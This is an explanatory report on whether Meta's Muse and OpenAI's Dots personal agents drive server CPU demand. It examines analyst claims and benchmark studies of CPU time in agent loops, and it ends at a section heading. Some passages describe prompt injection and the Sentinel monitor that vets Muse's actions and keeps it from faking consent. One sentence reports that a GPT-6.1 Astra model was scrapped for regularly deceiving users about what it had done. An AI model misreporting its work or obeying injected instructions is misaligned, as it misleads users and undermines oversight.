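# Personal AI agents and the demand for AMD and Intel server CPUs

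## What are Muse and Dots, and what was reported about processors?

Muse and Dots are personal AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for one person using that person's accounts and data, often in the background. Meta launched Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026, and OpenAI announced Dots on September 29. Each gives its user a computer in the cloud and keeps working there after the user closes the app. That autumn, a number of analysts and technology journalists argued that agents working for hours on their own computers are raising demand for the server processors that AMD and Intel sell.

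The processors in question are CPUs (central processing units), the general-purpose chips that run operating systems, browsers and ordinary programs. A server CPU contains many cores, each of which is an independent processing unit. AMD sells its server CPUs under the name EPYC, Intel under the name Xeon. For most of the AI boom, the scarce chip had been the GPU (graphics processing unit), which does many identical calculations at once and runs most large AI models. Meta gives each Muse user a virtual machine (VM) in the cloud, which is a computer defined in software. It shares a physical server with other VMs but cannot access them. Because one server can host many VMs, a company can offer every user a computer without buying a physical machine for each, but it needs enough processors for all the VMs that are busy at the same time.

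### The claim and its sources

*AI智能体引爆CPU需求 CPU成算力新核心* (中财网, 2026; roughly, "AI agents ignite CPU demand, and the CPU becomes the new core of computing power") ties Dots and Muse to the chip market more directly than the other October reports. The article, dated October 9 and published by a Chinese financial news site, briefly summarizes research from a financial institution that the site does not name. The analysts held that Dots and Muse are giving everyone an always-on cloud computer, and that agents running day and night shift the CPU from supporting the GPU to doing the work itself. They said the CPU accounts for up to 90.6% of the time an agent's task takes to run, and that data centers are moving from one CPU for every eight GPUs toward one for every GPU.

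As evidence for this argument, 中财网 reports that AMD's revenue grew 50% year on year in the second quarter of 2026, and Intel's grew 25%. It also reports that buyers were waiting 25 to 30 weeks for delivery. Intel had raised its prices three times during the year, while AMD had sold out its new EPYC 9006 series and was taking orders for 2028, according to the report. It adds that people had downloaded Muse more than five million times in three weeks.

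The revenue figures cannot reflect either product, since the second quarter ended in June and Muse came out in September. Long waits and higher prices do point to a shortage, but they don't show who is buying the processors. Only the download figures concern a personal agent, and a download doesn't mean that a virtual machine is running. The 90.6% figure is a maximum. The analysts favored shares in the server maker Inspur and the CPU designer Hygon, Chinese firms that gain if Chinese buyers switch to domestic processors. They cite AMD and Intel mainly as proof that CPUs are scarce.

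A second digest, 中财网's *Muse引爆个人AI热潮 CPU成数据中心新核心* (2026) ("Muse ignites a personal AI craze"), followed on October 13. It bases its case on Muse alone and cites the same five million downloads. It gives the traditional ratio as one CPU to between four and eight GPUs and, like the first digest, expects the ratio to move close to one to one. Neither digest specifies whether the ratio counts chips or cores, which matters a good deal because a single server CPU can have more than a hundred cores. The second digest also relies on AMD's forecast of a $220 billion server CPU market in 2030, and AMD has an interest in a high forecast because it sells server CPUs.

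The argument had already appeared on September 29, hours before OpenAI presented Dots, in 中财网's *Muse引爆个人Agent革命 CPU需求进入爆发拐点* (2026) ("Muse ignites a personal agent revolution"), which summarized another unnamed institution's note on Muse. Those analysts explained the mechanism in more detail. Muse drives a real browser, compiles code and runs several helper agents in parallel, they said, and this is all general-purpose computing, so CPU speed limits how quickly Muse finishes a task. They listed AMD, Intel, Nvidia, Arm and Amazon as beneficiaries, with AMD first.

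The site said the expansion had already begun, citing both Meta's contract for tens of millions of cores of Amazon's Graviton server CPU and the millions of EPYC processors in Meta's infrastructure. But Meta also runs Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and the totals don't show how much of this capacity is for Muse. Tasks that run on Graviton also don't need a processor from AMD or Intel.

The most concrete link between a personal agent and a particular chip comes from the hardware press. Roach (2026), in *Meta Muse runs agents on AMD EPYC Turin hosts*, reported on September 25 that Muse's virtual machines, each with two cores and 8 GB of memory, run on 128-core AMD processors. This is good evidence that Muse ran on AMD chips in its first weeks, but it doesn't show how many Meta needed or whether it bought any for Muse.

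The October coverage of Intel is about agents in general. Schilling (2026) reported in *Agentische KI*, on the German site Hardwareluxx, that Intel was profiting "more and more" from agentic AI, the industry's term for AI that carries out tasks itself. On October 28 Cho Min-sung, who heads technology at Intel Korea, told a conference in Seoul that companies now routinely use two or three AI systems in their work. Jeon (2026), in *인텔코리아, "에이전틱 AI 시대, CPU가 핵심 인프라로 부상"* ("Intel Korea: CPU emerges as core infrastructure in the age of agentic AI"), summed up the company's view as a shift away from infrastructure centered on the GPU. Intel has an obvious interest in that view. The view may still be right, but it concerns businesses and doesn't depend on whether anyone uses Muse.

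So one headline can cover several claims that need different evidence. Agents of every kind, including those that write software for companies, may be using more CPUs. Personal agents may be adding to that use, by a lot or a little. Investors may also expect such growth and bid up AMD and Intel shares before Muse or Dots has led to the sale of any extra processors. The October digests do not distinguish between these claims.

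### Muse

Users message Muse as they would a friend, in its own app, on the web or in WhatsApp. The examples in Meta's launch post, *Introducing Muse* (2026), are mostly chores, such as selling a car for more money, lowering a bill, booking travel or turning a saved Instagram recipe into a grocery list. To do them, the agent opens a browser, fills out forms and negotiates. It continues longer tasks after the user closes the app, and contacts the user when something changes or when it needs permission, for instance before sending an email or paying for something.

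The agent runs on Muse Spark. Meta released version 1.3 of the model on September 2, six days before the launch. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, told Axios that the update would help with products such as personal agents (*Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026).

The agent and the user's data sit on a dedicated virtual machine with its own browser, which Meta calls Muse Secure VM. The investment newsletter UncoverAlpha, drawing on a security post by Meta's Tarek Sheasha, describes an isolated Linux computer for every user, with enough processing power and memory to compile code, run sub-agents and start jobs on a schedule. *What is Meta Muse?* (2026), by eesel, a company that sells AI agents to businesses, reports that data leaves the virtual machine only for inference (running a trained model to produce output) and telemetry (technical data that software sends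 back to its maker), so Muse Spark runs somewhere else. The browser, the files, the agent's tools and the checks on its behavior stay on the virtual machine, and running them is work for a CPU.

A separate agent named Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine as Muse, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it. Meta designed this partly to guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or an email. As eesel describes it, Muse can only propose an action. Sentinel examines every network request that would leave the machine and every action in a connected service, then allows it, refuses it or asks the user. A request that has touched private data loses any automatic approval. When Sentinel asks, execution stops and the question appears in the app's interface, outside the conversation with Muse. The user's answer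 goes directly to Sentinel, so Muse cannot fake consent through the conversation, even if it is following an attacker's instructions.

Some of this uses processor time, since Sentinel shares the virtual machine with the agent it supervises. The approval step, by contrast, can leave the agent idle. An agent that started an errand in the morning may have spent most of the day waiting for its owner to tap a button. How long an agent runs is therefore a poor measure of how much computing it does, which the phrase "always-on cloud computer" tends to obscure.

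Meta also promised that later in 2026 it would release Muse Confidential VM, a version that encrypts the whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds.

The launch post describes Muse as free for most of what people need, with subscriptions for those who want more, but gives no prices. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* reports prices of $20 a month for a plan called Power and $100 for one called Maximum. Meta expects most people to stay on the free tier. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said the company plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer. The free tier could make the processor count large because each free user also gets a dedicated virtual machine, so the number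 of machines can grow far beyond the number of subscribers.

### Dots

OpenAI presented Dots at DevDay, its developer conference in San Francisco. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describes them as "always-on agents in ChatGPT" that keep making progress between conversations. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and sets what it may do without asking. Each dot has "its own cloud computer". The notes do not explain how that computer is built, so there is no description of it as detailed as the one of Muse's virtual machine.

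In *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, Riley (2026) reported from the launch that users can open the cloud computer at any time and watch what the agent is doing. Through plugins, a dot can reach more than 4,000 apps. It takes messages and calls in ChatGPT and answers in Slack and Teams. With permission, it can also work directly on its owner's laptop, so part of the load runs on the laptop's processor instead of one bought for a data center. When one early tester forgot to bill a publication, his dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it.

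Nobody asked for that invoice. When a dot has no assignment, it looks for ways to be useful, which OpenAI calls proactive research. During that time, its connections to the user's apps are read-only. Actions that could affect the user's accounts or share information must first pass a check called auto-review, and a separate monitoring system can pause or stop the agent. Proactive research is the feature that matters most for estimating processor demand because, unlike chatbot use, it isn't limited by how often people type, only by whatever limit the company sets.

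The model behind Dots was the original GPT-6 Astra. The day before DevDay, OpenAI had announced that it was scrapping a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the newer model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. According to the Platformer summary, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other executives took care to assure people that Dots would use the older model, which the company considered much better aligned.

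At launch, OpenAI gradually released Dots to adults on two paid plans, ChatGPT Pro and Business Premium, but excluded Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Enterprise customers got a beta version that was off by default. Pro, the cheapest individual plan with Dots, started at $100 a month, the same price as Muse's most expensive plan (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Altman told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that access was limited partly because of the amount of computing Dots needs. Use of Dots did not count toward subscribers' allowances for the first month, so early activity may not show how much people would use it once it did.

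When the October digests appeared, Dots had been out for at most two weeks, and only to subscribers on expensive plans. On November 20, Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* that OpenAI was running a trial on ChatGPT Plus, the $20 tier. On December 2, OpenAI opened Dots to Plus subscribers worldwide. It also extended them to the European countries left out in September, to the cheaper Business Standard plan and, by default, to Enterprise (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). The company credited efficiency gains for the expansion. There is still no free version, although Altman told reporters at DevDay to expect a mass-market product for billions of people someday.

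At DevDay, where it launched Dots, OpenAI also previewed specialist agents that employers can set up for one defined job, such as procurement or invoice processing. Each has its own identity and credentials. These agents are easy to confuse with personal agents and may eventually need a great many CPUs, but that would be business demand.

### How they differ from a chatbot and from OpenClaw

A chatbot answers a message and then does nothing until the next one arrives. It can explain the charges on an internet bill when someone asks. A dot can be given a standing assignment to watch the bill, to use Keverenge's example, and can flag a price rise months later and look for a better deal. A computer has to check the bill in the meantime, which requires a CPU, if only for a few seconds at a time.

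Personal agents are less distinct from other AI products than the marketing suggests. Chatbots have for years run web searches and small programs while answering, and those use CPUs too. Other agents also keep working while the user is away. On the same day as Dots, OpenAI introduced Codex Cloud in its release notes. It gives each programming task an isolated workspace and continues while the developer's computer is asleep. There is little difference for a server between hosting a virtual machine that is fixing software and one that is shopping for a television. This is a practical reason why the chipmakers' sales figures will not separate personal agents from the rest.

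OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that became popular earlier in 2026, differs in that it runs on the user's own machine by default. Fast Feed's summary of Meta's announcement lists it among the viral agents that Meta was trying to compete with. OpenClaw may also have directly inspired Muse. In May, Claw Times relayed a report by The Information that Meta was training an agent, internally named Hatch, that was explicitly inspired by OpenClaw. According to eesel, Hatch is also the code name for Muse's virtual machine.

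OpenClaw does much the same things for its owner as Muse, but it affects the processor market differently. When OpenClaw opens a browser or runs a script on a laptop, it uses a CPU the user already owns, and only the calls to the AI model go to a data center. Muse runs the browser and the script in the data center too, so the same task takes up server capacity that someone has to buy. OpenClaw adds to that demand as well if a user installs it on a rented server. Demand for AMD and Intel server CPUs therefore depends on how many personal agents run in the cloud and how busy they are there, not just on how many people use them.

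### Sequence of events

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The Information reports on Meta's internal agent Hatch |
| September 2 | Meta releases the model Muse Spark 1.3 |
| September 8 | Meta launches Muse in the United States, with a free tier |
| September 25 | Roach reports that Muse runs on AMD EPYC processors |
| September 29 | 中财网 publishes a digest linking Muse to CPU demand; OpenAI announces Dots for Pro and Business Premium subscribers |
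| October 9 | 中财网 publishes a digest linking both Muse and Dots to CPU demand |
| October 13 | 中财网 publishes a further digest, on Muse |
| October 28 | Intel Korea makes its case for the CPU in agentic AI at a Seoul conference |
| November 20 | Dent reports a test of Dots on the $20 Plus plan |
| December 2 | OpenAI opens Dots to Plus subscribers worldwide |

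## Why does an AI agent need a CPU when the model runs on a GPU?

A language model takes in text or images and produces text. It can produce a request to open a web page, but other software, which runs on a CPU, has to open the page. An agent therefore switches between the GPU and the CPU, often many times in a single task.

### The agent loop

Developers call the program that connects a model to its tools a harness. In Muse, the harness runs on the user's virtual machine and the model runs elsewhere. Suppose a user asks what a pair of headphones costs at a certain shop. The work goes around a loop:

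1. On a CPU, the harness combines the user's request, the agent's standing instructions and the results so far into one text, and sends it to the model.
2. On a GPU, the model processes the text and produces the next step, such as a request to open the shop's page. Such a request is a tool call.
3. On a CPU, the harness parses the request, which means working out which tool it names and with what inputs. In Muse, Sentinel also checks at this point whether the action may go ahead.
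4. The tool runs, again on a CPU. A browser fetches the page, runs the scripts in it and lays out the text. Some of this step is spent waiting for the shop's server.
5. The harness adds the result to the text and returns to step 1.

The loop ends when the model answers the user instead of making another tool call. One turn can involve more than one model. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes a service that uses separate models and classifiers to inspect the main model's inputs and outputs.

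*Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Georgia Tech and Intel, distinguishes agents that the model steers from agents that an ordinary program steers. Such a program might run a web search, produce a summary and then call the model once. The paper points out that most tools either run on the CPU or depend on it to manage them.

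The researchers also found that the CPU and GPU were busy at largely separate times. The GPU was idle while the agent's tools ran, and the CPU did only light housekeeping while the model ran. A large service can avoid some of this waste by having the GPU process other users' requests while it waits. That works only if the CPUs finish their work quickly enough to keep the GPU supplied with requests, so a company with expensive GPUs has a reason to buy enough CPUs even if each agent uses little CPU time.

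### Why each processor suits its part

A language model multiplies lists of numbers by large tables of numbers, called matrices, to produce each word or piece of a word. Multiplying a list of 10,000 numbers by a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix takes 100 million multiplications. No multiplication depends on the result of another, so a chip can do thousands at once. An Nvidia H100 GPU has more than 16,000 small cores for this work, according to the financial data company FactSet (2026).

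Using a shop's website is different because each step can depend on the result of the one before. The program has to close a cookie notice if one appears, and look for another seller if the headphones are out of stock. Programmers call these choices branches. Thousands of extra cores don't speed up this sequence, because the computer has to finish each step before it can determine which branch to take next. GPU cores also work in groups that carry out the same instruction together, so when tasks in a group take different branches, the group must run the branches one after another while some of its cores sit idle.

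A CPU has far fewer cores than a GPU, but each is fast and can follow its own program. AMD's newest server CPUs, code-named Venice, have up to 256 cores. One chip can run a browser for one user, a compiler for another and a spreadsheet for a third, all independently. According to FactSet, most of an agent's loop, apart from the call to the model, is sequential logic of this kind.

### Three kinds of CPU work

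Agents create work for CPUs in three places, and often different companies pay for the processors.

Host CPUs sit in the same servers as the GPUs, feed them data, schedule their jobs and collect the results. A host CPU has work to do whenever a model runs, even when a chatbot answers a question without using tools. Agents add to this work because they call the model repeatedly. AMD's *Why is everyone talking about CPUs and agentic AI?*, a sales brochure, also argues that more calls to models require more GPUs, and that every GPU depends on a CPU.

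Other CPUs run the agents' own virtual machines and tools. Muse and Dots move this work from the user's laptop to the data center. It doesn't need a GPU nearby, and users who have inspected their Muse virtual machines found none.

The rest are ordinary servers, which run the databases, shops, booking systems and search engines that existed before agents and that agents now use too. AMD notes that a person can use only a few tools at a time, while one agent project can send many requests in parallel. The brochure cites a figure from the data company Databricks that AI agents now create 80% of the databases on its platform. But an agent can create a database for a test and delete it a minute later, so the number of databases is a poor measure of how hard the processors work. Agents also replace some visits that people would have made themselves, so only the additional visits add to a shop's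 load. The increase may still be large if an agent checks a price every hour when a person would have checked it twice.

FactSet reports that AMD and Arm both divide the market in roughly this way, and that AMD expects agent servers to make up more than half of it by 2030. The different jobs also need different chips. Nvidia's 88-core Vera and AMD's planned 72-core Verano are designed to move data to GPUs quickly, while chips with very many cores suit running large numbers of agents at the same time.

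The distinction matters for the CPU-to-GPU ratio the October digests relied on. FactSet applies a similar ratio to host CPUs only, and describes it as moving from one CPU per eight GPUs toward one per four, and perhaps eventually to one for every one or two. If Meta puts Muse's virtual machines on servers without GPUs, FactSet's ratio doesn't include those CPUs. That ratio could stay flat while demand from personal agents rose sharply, or rise without any demand from them.

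### Watching a price for 30 days

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy the headphones if they drop below $200, and the price finally drops on the thirtieth day.

| Step | What is happening |
|---|---|
| The model turns the request into a plan | GPU work |
| The harness saves the price limit and a schedule | CPU work |
| No check is due | Waiting |
| A timer starts a check and a browser loads the page | CPU work, at the agent's company and at the shop |
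| A short program compares the price with the limit | CPU work |
| The price has dropped, and the model plans the purchase | GPU work |
| The agent fills in the order form | CPU work, with a GPU call for each decision |
| The agent asks the user to approve the payment | Waiting |
| The browser submits the order and the shop processes it | CPU work |
| The model writes a confirmation and the harness sends it | GPU work, then CPU work |

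If the agent checks once an hour for 30 days, it makes 720 checks. Assume, for illustration, that each check occupies one processor thread for five seconds. The checks then use one hour of processor time in total. Checking every minute over the same 30 days would use 60 hours, so the errand's length is almost no guide to the load.

The GPU's share of the work depends on whether the agent uses the model for each check. In the table, a short program compares the price with the limit, so the model doesn't run between the first day and the last. Muse can write and run such programs. If an agent instead sent the page to the model at every check, perhaps because the shop keeps changing its layout, the errand would need at least 720 additional model calls.

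Meta's launch material says that each user's computer comes with a browser, but XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026) ("Meta's AI Muse runs on one cloud PC per person") reports that the browser itself runs in a separate virtual environment, which the agent reaches through an intermediary. A task that uses the browser, such as a price check, therefore takes processor time outside the user's own machine, and counting only the users' machines leaves that time out.

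### Computing or merely reserved

The agent is idle for nearly the whole month, and the computing resources it keeps while idle depend on how the company runs its machines.

The two processors that a Muse user sees are vCPUs, the units in which virtual machines receive processing power. A vCPU often corresponds to one thread of a physical core, since many server cores can run two streams of instructions at once. As XenoSpectrum stresses, having two vCPUs doesn't mean that Meta sets aside two physical cores for each user. A virtual machine usually takes processor time only when it has work to do, so the server can give the idle time to another machine. Cloud companies therefore often assign more vCPUs than a server has threads, which is called overcommitment.

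Memory is harder to share than CPU cores because a waiting program still needs its data. Each Muse machine shows about 7.7 GiB of memory. If Meta reserved all of it for every user, idle agents could fill a server's memory while its cores were mostly unused. But XenoSpectrum reports that one user found his machine could return unused memory to the server, so an idle Muse machine may take up much less than 7.7 GiB.

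A company can also shut the machine down. Adwankar's *The box an agent runs in* examines the cloud version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. When a session goes idle, the system stops the virtual machine and ends its programs, but keeps the disk. A new message starts a machine with the same disk, and the harness is running again after about 6.4 seconds. Muse may handle idle machines differently, but Claude Code shows that an agent can seem always on to its user while using only storage when idle.

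Between checks on the headphones, the agent's machine could be in one of three states. It could be stopped and occupy only disk space, though starting it again can take longer than the check itself. It could be running but idle, which mainly takes up memory. Or a company could dedicate physical cores to it, which would be simple but extremely wasteful. Over 720 hours, two vCPUs provide a nominal 1,440 hours of processor time, and the hourly checks use a total of one hour.

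The phrase "CPUs power long-running agents" covers all of these cases. A million agents watching prices could occupy two million cores or share a small fraction of that number.

A company must buy enough processors for its busiest moments, so average use alone doesn't determine how many it needs. If every price check started on the hour, most of the cores would be needed for only a few seconds each hour. But users don't mind whether a price check runs at 9:00 or 9:07, so the company can spread background jobs out or run them at night, when fewer people are using their agents. It has less freedom to delay work when a user is watching the screen.

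### What makes the load grow

Background work adds load at any hour, because a scheduled job can run while the user is asleep and start other jobs. If a service starts many such jobs without being asked, as Dots can, its load may grow with its number of users even on days when few of them open the app.

Parallel sub-agents, which are helper agents that each take on part of a job, mostly do about the same total work as a single agent but use more cores for a shorter time. For example, four sub-agents might each compare a quarter of the available flights. The total rises if they search more widely than a single agent would or repeat each other's work. Sheasha writes that Muse launches "swarms of subagents". James (2026), in *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem*, found 113 sub-agent records in the files that Muse exported for him, although the records don't show how many ran at once. On a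 machine with two vCPUs, a swarm of any size can use only two threads at a time. The rest of its work has to wait, run in the separate browser environment or go to other companies' servers.

Tests by Raj and colleagues show what happens when too many tools compete for CPU cores. They ran an agent that summarizes web pages on servers with 64 and 72 cores. When they doubled the number of simultaneous requests from 64 to 128, the average summary took about twice as long, while the time for the model's part barely changed. More cores would help, but better scheduling also helped, without extra hardware. Under a steady stream of requests, the 72-core server completed 1.7 times as many per second when it handled at most 64 at once instead of 256. Some of the apparent CPU shortage may therefore be a software problem. The models in these tests were small, with up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers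 a model learns in training). A larger model would take longer over each decision and send tool calls to the CPU less often.

Longer tasks add load because they take more turns of the loop. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that agents can complete, which it calls their time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models are quickly getting better at AI research and development, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. On METR's original plot, the best models' time horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the November update added tasks that would take people far longer.

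These lengths are in human working time, not the agent's running time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a horizon as the time human experts take on tasks at which a model should succeed half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, it was around 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At four times human speed, an agent would take four hours on a 16-hour task, and the CPU would be busy for only part of that time.

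Checking a price every hour for a month is a very short task done 720 times rather than a month-long task, so it doesn't require a model with a long horizon. METR similarly treats a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split the work. A typical long task in METR's sense is debugging a complicated program, where each repair exposes another fault. The agent has to run the program again after each repair, which is CPU work, so rising horizons affect demand from coding agents more directly than demand from agents that run errands.

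The trend in METR's time horizons is also more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Models also do worse on tasks where success is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that in one METR test, staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

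*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's results with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The 80% standard is stricter than METR's 50%, and the comparison uses extrapolations instead of METR's own measurements. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to use a model's time horizon to forecast how many hours of work companies will give their agents, let alone how many CPUs that work will need.

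## How much of an agent's running time is spent on the CPU?

Researchers have measured the CPU's share of an agent's running time at anywhere from 2% to about 90%. At the low end, an agent runs short commands on data files and spends nearly all its time waiting for the model. At the high end, a system searches 305 GB of text on the server's CPU before it sends anything to the model. Most of the figures come from benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and none of the studies measured Muse or Dots.

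### Where the 90.6% comes from

The October 9 digest's figure of 90.6% appears in the November 2025 version of the Georgia Tech and Intel study, *A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI*. Raj, Wang and Krishna (2025) timed five systems on a server with a 48-core Intel CPU and an Nvidia B200 GPU. The 90.6% is the maximum, measured on Haystack, a question-answering system that searches a large collection of web text for passages relevant to each question and gives them to a model. The search took 6 to 8 seconds, and the model took at most half a second. Depending on the set of questions, the search made up 84.5% to 90.6% of the total time.

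Haystack is barely an agent. The researchers classify it as a system that goes once through steps an ordinary program has fixed in advance. Its search also takes an unusual amount of computation, because it compares the question with every passage in the collection instead of accepting probable matches. An agent that shops for headphones does nothing like this. The researchers chose the method because an earlier study had found that exact search leads to better answers, and because the collection was too big for the GPU's memory.

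The share was lower for an agent that writes software, which spent 43.8% to 78.7% of its time running code, depending on the benchmark. Another of the five systems, Toolformer, sent math problems to the online calculator WolframAlpha, which added 1.4 to 1.7 seconds. The paper counts this as tool processing on the CPU, but WolframAlpha does the math on its own computers. When the researchers sent many requests at once, the calls took almost no extra time, which suggests that the local CPU was mostly waiting.

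The paper has since changed its title, and its headline figure is now "up to 88%". That maximum comes from ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, when it works on heavy molecules. The paper also gives a share of up to 89% for document search on a server with an Nvidia H200 GPU. The 90.6% figure is therefore from a superseded version, though the correction is small. The digest's bigger error was to apply a maximum from one CPU-heavy workload to agents in general.

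### Agents that mostly wait for the model

In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse. They ran Claude Code with two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B, on a server with two Nvidia H100 GPUs and an Intel Xeon CPU. Across five benchmarks, tools took 2% to 29% of the running time and the model took the rest. The tools' share was lowest, at 2% to 4%, on DABStep, a set of data analysis tasks. It reached 17.7% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, and 17.6% on Terminal-Bench, where the agent works through a command line.

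Of the five benchmarks, GAIA most resembles the errands people give a personal agent. It tests general assistants, often with questions that require using the web. Tools took up to 28.7% of the running time on GAIA, but that figure probably overstates the CPU's share because it includes time spent waiting for websites to respond. The researchers also counted a sub-agent as a tool of the agent that launched it, even though sub-agents call the model too. A call to a sub-agent on GAIA lasted about 5 to 15 minutes on average, depending on the model.

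Souvik Kundu of Intel co-wrote both this paper and the revised version of the other, so Intel's interest in selling CPUs probably doesn't explain the gap between the two papers.

Other tests gave results in between. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw and two other open-source agents, Hermes and OpenHands, on a server with 96 CPU cores and one H100. Tools took 13% to 48% of the time, and the harness took up to 9%. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ten applications, including agents that operate a browser, a desktop and office software. In five of them, tools and the environments they run in took most of the time or about as much time as the model.

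### Local tools and remote services

A slow tool may use little local CPU time. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) separated time spent in local tools from time spent waiting for web services and for the model. They ran the tools on a rented virtual machine with 24 vCPUs on an AMD EPYC chip, while the model, Gemini 3 Flash, ran on Google's servers. They recorded the model's responses once and replayed them in later tests, so every test repeated the same steps.

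| Task | Time in local tools | Average CPU use | Speed-up from 2 to 8 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from a local store of Wikipedia passages | 62% | 86% | 13 times |
| Searching the web | 10.5% | 14% | 1.04 times |
| Writing and repairing code | 39% | 22% | 1.88 times |

The CPU percentages appear to refer to a single core, since the question-answering agent never used more than about two cores. The last column comes from one benchmark per task.

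The local CPU limits the question-answering agent. With four times as many cores, it ran more than four times as fast, probably because two cores could not keep up with the requests and a queue formed. The web search agent depends on remote services. It spent 49% of its time waiting for them, and although it was among the slowest agents in the study, it used the least CPU. The CPU limits coding only some of the time. When the researchers sent requests for BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, 12 times as often, each took 6.4 times as long, mainly because the disk was already writing at close to its maximum speed.

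The researchers then tried to speed up the agents without adding cores. Limiting the number of tools running at once to the number of cores made the question-answering agent 3.2 times as fast on average, but the coding agent took 2.8 times as long because its commands had to queue. In another test, all three agents shared six cores. The researchers gave three cores to question answering, two to coding and one to web search, and limited simultaneous tools only for question answering. Compared with giving each agent two cores, this cut the average time per request by 32%. Question answering became 5.4 times as fast, while web search took 28% longer. With 12 cores, the average fell by 23%.

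A company that runs many kinds of agents can pursue such gains instead of buying processors. The gains also show that the general claim that agents need more CPU cores is a poor guide to what any particular agent needs, since extra cores would hardly help the web searcher.

### How a faster GPU raises the CPU's share

Suppose an agent takes 100 seconds to complete a task, with 80 seconds spent running the model and 20 spent running tools that keep one CPU core busy. The company then installs GPUs that run the model four times as fast.

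| | Old GPU | Faster GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 80 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Tools on the CPU | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Total | 100 seconds | 40 seconds |
| CPU's share of the time | 20% | 50% |

The CPU's share rises from 20% to 50%, but the task takes as much CPU work as before. In general, if the tools take *C* seconds, the model takes *G* seconds on the old GPU and the new GPU is *s* times as fast, the CPU's share is *C* / (*C* + *G*/*s*). As *s* grows, the share approaches 100% while *C* stays the same.

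In the revised paper by Raj and colleagues, the model's share of Toolformer's time fell from 88% to 77% on a server with a faster GPU. The formula gives the same change if the model ran about 2.2 times as fast and the tools took as long as before. In coding, the tools' share rose from 38% or less to as much as 65%. The servers also had different CPUs, so the GPU may not explain the whole change.

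Faster models increase CPU demand if people have more work to give their agents. A coding agent with a long list of repairs can use the time it saves to start the next one. In the example above, it would complete 90 tasks an hour instead of 36, and its tools would use 30 minutes of core time an hour instead of 12. An agent that checks a price once an hour would still make 24 checks a day with a faster model.

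Faster model responses can also make tool calls compete for CPU cores more often. When Choi and colleagues slowed the model's responses to a third of their original speed, the coding agent gained only 9% from having eight cores instead of two, compared with 88% at the original speed. Slower responses spread the tool calls out, so fewer of them competed for a core.

### When too few cores hold up the GPU

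Host CPUs can also delay an agent if they don't keep the GPUs supplied with work. Chung, Jia and colleagues studied this in *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference*, which first appeared in March 2026. They ran three models on servers with four or eight GPUs and varied the number of CPU cores from one more than the number of GPUs to eight per GPU. They timed how long a separate, shorter request waited for the first word of its answer while a steady stream of long requests kept the server busy.

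On long inputs, the answer began 1.47 to 7.11 times sooner with plenty of CPU cores than with the fewest. In some tests with few cores, the request hit the 200-second time limit without an answer. The GPUs did their calculations just as fast with few cores, but exchanging results took them 3.47 times as long. GPUs that share a model have to exchange results repeatedly, and each exchange waits until the last GPU has received its instructions from the CPU.

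An agent's conversations grow long, which adds to the CPU's work. Before a model can process text, the CPU must split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The GPU can reuse most of its work from earlier turns of the agent loop, but common server software makes the CPU split the whole conversation again each turn. In the longest tests, this splitting took up to about 80% of the wait for the first word of the response.

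That 80% isn't a share of the whole task. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, reading the input took at most 9% of the model's time and writing the output took the rest, so a long delay before the first word can be a small part of an agent's running time.

The economic argument for more host CPU cores is still strong. Chung and colleagues calculate that adding 16 vCPUs to a rented server with eight H100s would raise its price of $55.04 an hour by about 1.5%, and an idle GPU costs far more than that. But the same server already comes with 24 vCPUs for each GPU. The shortages they found were on shared servers, where users had often requested too few of the available cores. Part of the problem therefore calls for better settings rather than more chips.

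### Clock speed, cores and memory

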